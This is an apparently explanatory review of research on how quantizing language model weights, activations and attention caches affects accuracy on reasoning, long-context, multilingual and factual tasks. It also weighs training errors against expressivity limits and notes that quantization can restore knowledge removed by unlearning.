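Most published losses come from weight-only quantization, which leaves the activations at 16 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) rounded five models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) and *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested quantization down to 2 bits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested inputs of up to 128,000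 tokens, in 26 languages.

Fewer studies round only the other quantities. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) rounds activations. *Kitty* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026) round the attention cache. The table gives some of the largest losses, in percentage points of accuracy.

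| Task | Model | Low-bit numbers | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | weights, 3 bits | −38.6 | Lotfi and colleagues |
| The same | The same | weights, activations and cache, 4 bits | −19.2 | Lotfi and colleagues |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | weights, 2 bits | −75.2 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| The same | Qwen3-32B | weights, 2 bits | −28.0 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
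| Competitive programming | Qwen3-8B | weights, 3 bits | −10.2 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Finding a fact in a long text, many languages | Llama-3.1-70B | weights, 4 bits | −59 | Mekala and colleagues |
| Trivia questions without a source text | Qwen3-4B | activations, 4 bits | −11.2 | Sathyanarayanan and Xu |
| Algebra problems | Qwen3-8B | cache, 2 bits | −41.0 | Xia and colleagues |
| Finding facts in a long text | Llama-3.1-8B | cache, 1 bit | −36.4 | Dzikanyanga and colleagues |

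Milder rounding usually does little harm. The 1.5-billion-weight model in the first row largely kept its accuracy with 4-bit weights, and so did Qwen3-8B with a 4-bit cache. Across the five models that Mekala and colleagues tested, 8-bit formats lowered scores by less than one point on average, even when the activations were also 8-bit.

On coding tasks, quantization hurts performance more when the problem needs more reasoning. The 3-bit Qwen3-8B lost 10.2 points on competitive programming but only 1.2 on HumanEval+, a set of short functions to complete.

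The loss from 4-bit weights grew with the length of the input and averaged 23 points at 128,000 tokens. It also depended on the rounding method. Across all tasks, Mekala and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, a 4-bit floating-point format that popular libraries use by default. With NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points on the same test.

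Quantization tends to reduce performance more in languages other than English. With NF4, accuracy on the multilingual test fell by 14 points in widely written languages other than English, while no 4-bit method lowered accuracy in English by more than 4.6 points. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded the weights of models with fewer than 4 billion weights to 3 bits and found that perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports a loss of 8.0% in Yoruba for a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits, and almost none in Japanese. However, some rounding methods use a sample text to decide which weights need the most bits, and *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) argues that using an English sample does not disproportionately harm other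 languages.

Results on rare facts conflict. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models at 4 bits could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding activations mostly removed rare facts. But when Mekala and colleagues had models write biographies, 4-bit weights lowered scores most for very famous people. The models already scored poorly on obscure people at 16 bits, so those scores had less room to fall. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found modest losses in factual recall at 4 and 8 bits, and occasionally a gain.

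### Rounded attention caches

The cache stores key and value vectors for each earlier token. Attention scores each key by its dot product with the current token's query vector, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values.

Rounding a key can change which token gets the most attention. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and the two cached keys are (0.9, 0.44) and (0.5, 0.8). Their scores are 1.34 and 1.30, so the first token gets more attention. A 2-bit grid with the levels 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 rounds the keys to (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.9). The scores become 1.2 and 1.5, and the second token gets more attention. Rounding a cached value changes what a token contributes but not how much attention it gets.

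Xia and colleagues tested this difference by raising the precision of one part of the cache at a time in Qwen3-8B.

| Cache | Algebra problems | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 88.26% | 66.00% |
| 4 bits | 88.46% | 65.33% |
| 2 bits | 47.29% | 52.33% |
| 2 bits, but 16 for the first 32 tokens | 74.92% | 57.67% |
| the same, with 4-bit values | 82.50% | 64.33% |
| the same, with 4-bit keys | 87.92% | 64.33% |

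The first tokens of a text matter because models tend to give them very large attention weights, whatever they contain. Extra precision helped more in the keys than in the values on the algebra problems, but the two placements did equally well on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

These results show where the damage occurs, but they don't show that a 2-bit cache is too small to hold what the model needs. Llama-3.1-8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, so even at 1 bit each the cache has 65,536 bits per token, while identifying the token takes about 17. The damage more likely occurs because the rest of the network was trained to use precise keys and now receives coarse ones.

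Dzikanyanga and colleagues found that with a 1-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B usually still ranked the right next token among its leading candidates, but in the wrong order. They trained a small component that detects risky steps and corrects the scores of those candidates. With the cache still at 1 bit, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 83.2%, compared with 84.2% for a 16-bit cache. The rounding method also matters. Engineers often rotate keys before rounding to spread out large entries, but Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *FlagRot* that rotation can also create a peak in a key that was flat. Rotating only where it helps gained 2.9 points on 128,000-token inputs with a 2-bit cache.

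### Tests for the cause of a failure

An engineer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run the exact deployed file with the deployed settings | the failure appears in only one of the two setups | mismatched evaluation |
| Retrain the model in the same format | the score recovers | training or rounding had missed a good network |
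| Lengthen the input | the loss starts near zero and grows | too little internal precision, or errors that add up |
| Widen the network and keep the format | the failure disappears | the network was too small, or too hard to train at that size |
| Raise only the activation precision | the failure disappears | rounded activations, not rounded weights |

Successful retraining at the same size and precision is the firmest evidence that expressivity did not cause a failure, because it shows that a network of that size and format can do the task. If retraining fails, good weights may still exist that known methods cannot find, as in the binary perceptron. An improvement from widening the network is ambiguous because the extra weights add capacity and also make good low-bit settings more common.

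Comparing a quantized model with a second one can sometimes show, without retraining, whether expressivity limits explain a failure. Qwen-2.5-72B in NF4 is a 4-bit network about the size of Llama-3.1-70B, and it lost no points on the multilingual test. If the two models started from similar scores, the format and the size do not explain why Llama lost 59 points.

### Long reasoning with 2-bit weights

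Zheng and colleagues applied the retraining test to this failure. Their method, OnQ, first adjusts the rounded weights block by block. The 2-bit model then generates answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the original model's. Earlier methods trained on fixed texts, which did not include the rounded model's own mistakes. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B with 2-bit weights and 16-bit activations. AIME 24–26 combines three years of the competition.

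| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 24–26 | LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 95.53% | 71.85% | 73.59% |
| 2-bit weights, GPTQ without retraining | 1.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2-bit weights, ReasoningQAT (fixed texts) | 85.27% | 28.15% | 40.06% |
| 2-bit weights, OnQ (own answers) | 90.60% | 44.07% | 55.04% |

Retraining recovered about 95% of the accuracy lost on MATH-500. A 2-bit network of this size can therefore solve most of these problems, but GPTQ did not find the weights to do so. Limited expressivity can explain at most the remaining 5% of the loss.

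The 28-point gap on AIME remains, but it may not be a limit. Judging by ReasoningQAT alone would have put the ceiling at 28%, which later work in the table exceeded. With OnQ and 2-bit weights, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights kept 25%, 49% and 61% of their full-precision AIME scores. A shortage of capacity could explain this pattern, but so could training that works better in larger networks.

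The length test suggests that the limits of fixed precision do not explain the failure. The models fail more as their own answers get longer, but according to the theory, writing out steps removes the limits on constant-precision transformers. Their activations also kept 16 bits, so the theorems about low internal precision do not apply to them. Errors that build up from token to token fit the results better.

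Lotfi and colleagues found more direct evidence in the wrong answers. The 3-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model got 265 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 wrong, and in 139 of those it had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. The 16-bit version did this 19 times. The rounded model's probabilities differed most from the original's at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical symbols. Lowering the scores of fifty such words by a fixed amount cut these errors by up to 58%, without any training. In these cases the rounded model could evidently find the answer but did not stop once it had.

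The limit on answer length affects how large the failure looks. Alimaskina and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on science questions with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit model improved as the limit rose, while the 2-bit model's accuracy barely changed and it wrote far more. A test with a short limit would have hidden both the accuracy gap and the extra tokens. Across eight combinations of model and test where the 2-bit versions remained partly useful, they averaged 12,222 tokens per answer, against 1,792 at 16 bits. For single requests they were about four times slower than the 16-bit models, although each token took less time. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found longer reasoning at 3 and 4 bits even where accuracy held up.

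Accuracy may also depend on how the rounding was done. Both groups rounded Qwen3-8B to 2 bits with GPTQ-style methods and tested it on MATH-500. Alimaskina and colleagues measured 17.2% accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues measured 1.53%. Zheng and colleagues limited some of the rounded models to 8,192 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

Repairs also need to be checked before they count as evidence. Alimaskina and colleagues raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2% to 74.2% by detecting when the model repeats itself. If it has already given an answer, their system returns that answer. Otherwise, the 16-bit model starts the problem again, and the gains from those restarts are not evidence of what 2-bit weights can do.

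### Rare facts with 4-bit activations

It is unclear what caused the loss in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's experiments. They rounded the input of every linear layer to 4 bits and left the weights at 16 bits. With the clipping that gave the best perplexity, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. Each model lost three to seventeen times as many correct answers as it gained. Models were six to eight times as likely to lose a correct answer that none of the other three gave as one that all three gave.

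Raising only the activation precision removes this failure by construction. The weights never changed, so they still contain the facts, but the rounded activations prevent the network from retrieving them. The counting bound does not explain this failure, because it limits what the weights can store. Input length does not explain it either, because the questions are short.

Part of the loss came from how the activations were rounded. All the activations for a token shared one scale, so outliers did the same damage as they do among weights. If the activations are 40, 1, 0.5 and −1, the 4-bit step is 40/7, or 5.7, and the last three round to zero. To avoid this, engineers first multiply the activations by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. The four numbers become 20.25, 20.25, 20.75 and 18.75. After rounding and undoing the multiplication, they are 40.0, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5,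 so the small values are inaccurate but keep their signs.

The standard software could not build such a matrix for one layer width in Qwen3-4B. The usual workaround, rotating the activations in blocks of 512, left outliers behind. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that a full-width matrix exists, and using it cut the loss on trivia questions from 11.2 points to 6.0. About half of the original loss could be avoided without changing the number format.

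The other half could have either cause. The main comparison covers only methods that round a finished model without retraining its weights. Random noise of the same size removed the same kinds of facts, so rare facts seem to be fragile under any disturbance, and training might make them more robust. A suitable experiment would retrain the model with 4-bit activations to match the original's probabilities on texts that omit the test facts, so that the model could not simply relearn them from the texts. If the retrained model recovered the facts, rounding caused the loss; otherwise, the next step would be to widen the network.

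It is also unclear whether expressivity limits explain the losses in languages other than English. Thomas added small trainable corrections to the rounded weights, increasing the parameter count by 0.12% per language. These corrections recovered 70–83% of the lost perplexity for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test.

### The case that limits matter

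Exact arithmetic in one pass, such as summing a long list of numbers, is the best candidate for a failure caused by limited expressivity. The theorem of Feng and colleagues on constant-precision transformers holds for any training method, but it doesn't give the input length at which a particular deployed model must fail.

Very low-bit activations bring a model closer to the conditions of that theorem. The models Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested were unusable at 4 bits without rotation.

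On small devices, a developer cannot add weights to make up for lower precision, so the counting bound can matter. Suppose a model stores 2 bits of facts per weight. A 1-bit version with the same number of weights can store at most half of those facts, whatever the training method. A 4-bit version would have twice the capacity it needs. So unless the small 4-bit models in *Saying, Not Knowing* stored far more than 2 bits per weight, something other than the counting bound must explain why they lost definitions.

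Using more weights with fewer bits each also stops helping at some point. With OnQ, Qwen3-4B at 3 bits scored 76.3% on average over nine tests. Qwen3-8B at 2 bits scored only 70.7%, though its weights take more memory, about 2 gigabytes compared with 1.5, before counting scales and any layers left in 16 bits. Both beat the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 67.6% and needs about 3.4 gigabytes.

### The case that they do not

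Universal representation results rule out any absolute limit on what low-precision networks can express. But because these results require enormous networks, they are weak evidence about deployed models, for which the details of real hardware matter more.

Most chips keep running sums in 32 bits, so the simplest form of the counting argument does not apply to networks deployed on them. Take a unit with 999 inputs that are each 0 or 1, with every weight equal to 1 and a bias of −499. Its sum is positive exactly when at least 500 inputs are 1, so clipping the sum to the range from 0 to 1 gives the majority. The inputs, weights and output all fit into 4 bits, and only the sum and the bias need more. In the experiments of Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the values passed between layers also stayed at 16 bits. A theorem about networks that keep every internal value in a few bits does not cover such a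 model.

A model can also write intermediate steps, which removes the AC0 limit, or use a program to do the arithmetic. A language model that can run code can add a thousand numbers by copying them correctly into a line of code instead of computing the sum in its activations.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique et al., 2026) tested 4-bit weights in four models that could write a program, run it on examples and revise it up to five times. Across 115 programming problems and three random seeds, no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This is weak evidence that accuracy is unaffected, since the models solved only 5–14% of the problems at 16 bits. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored about 3 points lower with both rounding methods. Rounding can also make a model use tools less. Devstral, which was built to use tools, tried to run code on 42.0% of problems at 16 bits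 but on only 21.4% after rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ.

The evidence suggests that the losses measured so far come mainly from training and rounding. Retraining recovered most of the loss on MATH-500, adding a small component repaired the 1-bit cache, and better rotations reduced losses from rounded activations. A deployed failure clearly caused by limited expressivity would have to involve both low-bit activations and a task that allows no intermediate steps. None of the failures in the first table meets both conditions.

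### Rounding can change behavior without changing the score

In the coding experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts at 16 bits and 25 after AWQ rounding to 4 bits. It ran no code in 17 of the 16-bit successes, but after rounding, all 25 successes came from running and revising programs. Without code execution, the rounded model's performance would probably have collapsed, which the overall scores do not show. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single answers, where agreement with the original model fell before average accuracy did.

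The way a server handles a request can affect a quantized model's answers. When a request begins with text that the server has already processed, the server can reuse the stored cache or recompute it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that each method always gave the same answer when a request was repeated, but that the two methods often gave different answers once the model was quantized. In 20 of 1,300 comparisons, only one method gave the right answer. Reusing the cache was right in 13 of these and recomputing it in seven, a split compatible with chance, so neither method was clearly more accurate on average.

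Rounding can also undo a deliberate change to a model. Developers sometimes try to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, by training a finished model further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that much of the removed knowledge came back when they rounded such models to 4 bits. For methods designed to keep the model useful, rounding raised the average share of the targeted knowledge that remained from about a fifth to more than four fifths. Both that paper and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. The changes are often smaller than a rounding step, so the low-bit version of the retrained model is close to the low-bit version of the original.

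The network had therefore retained the knowledge, and tests at full precision had missed it. The evaluation was mismatched, because the low-bit model retained more knowledge than the full-precision test indicated. Developers who remove knowledge from a model have to repeat the test on the quantized version. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) did so for its own removal method and found that the model's memorization of the removed text stayed low at 4 bits.
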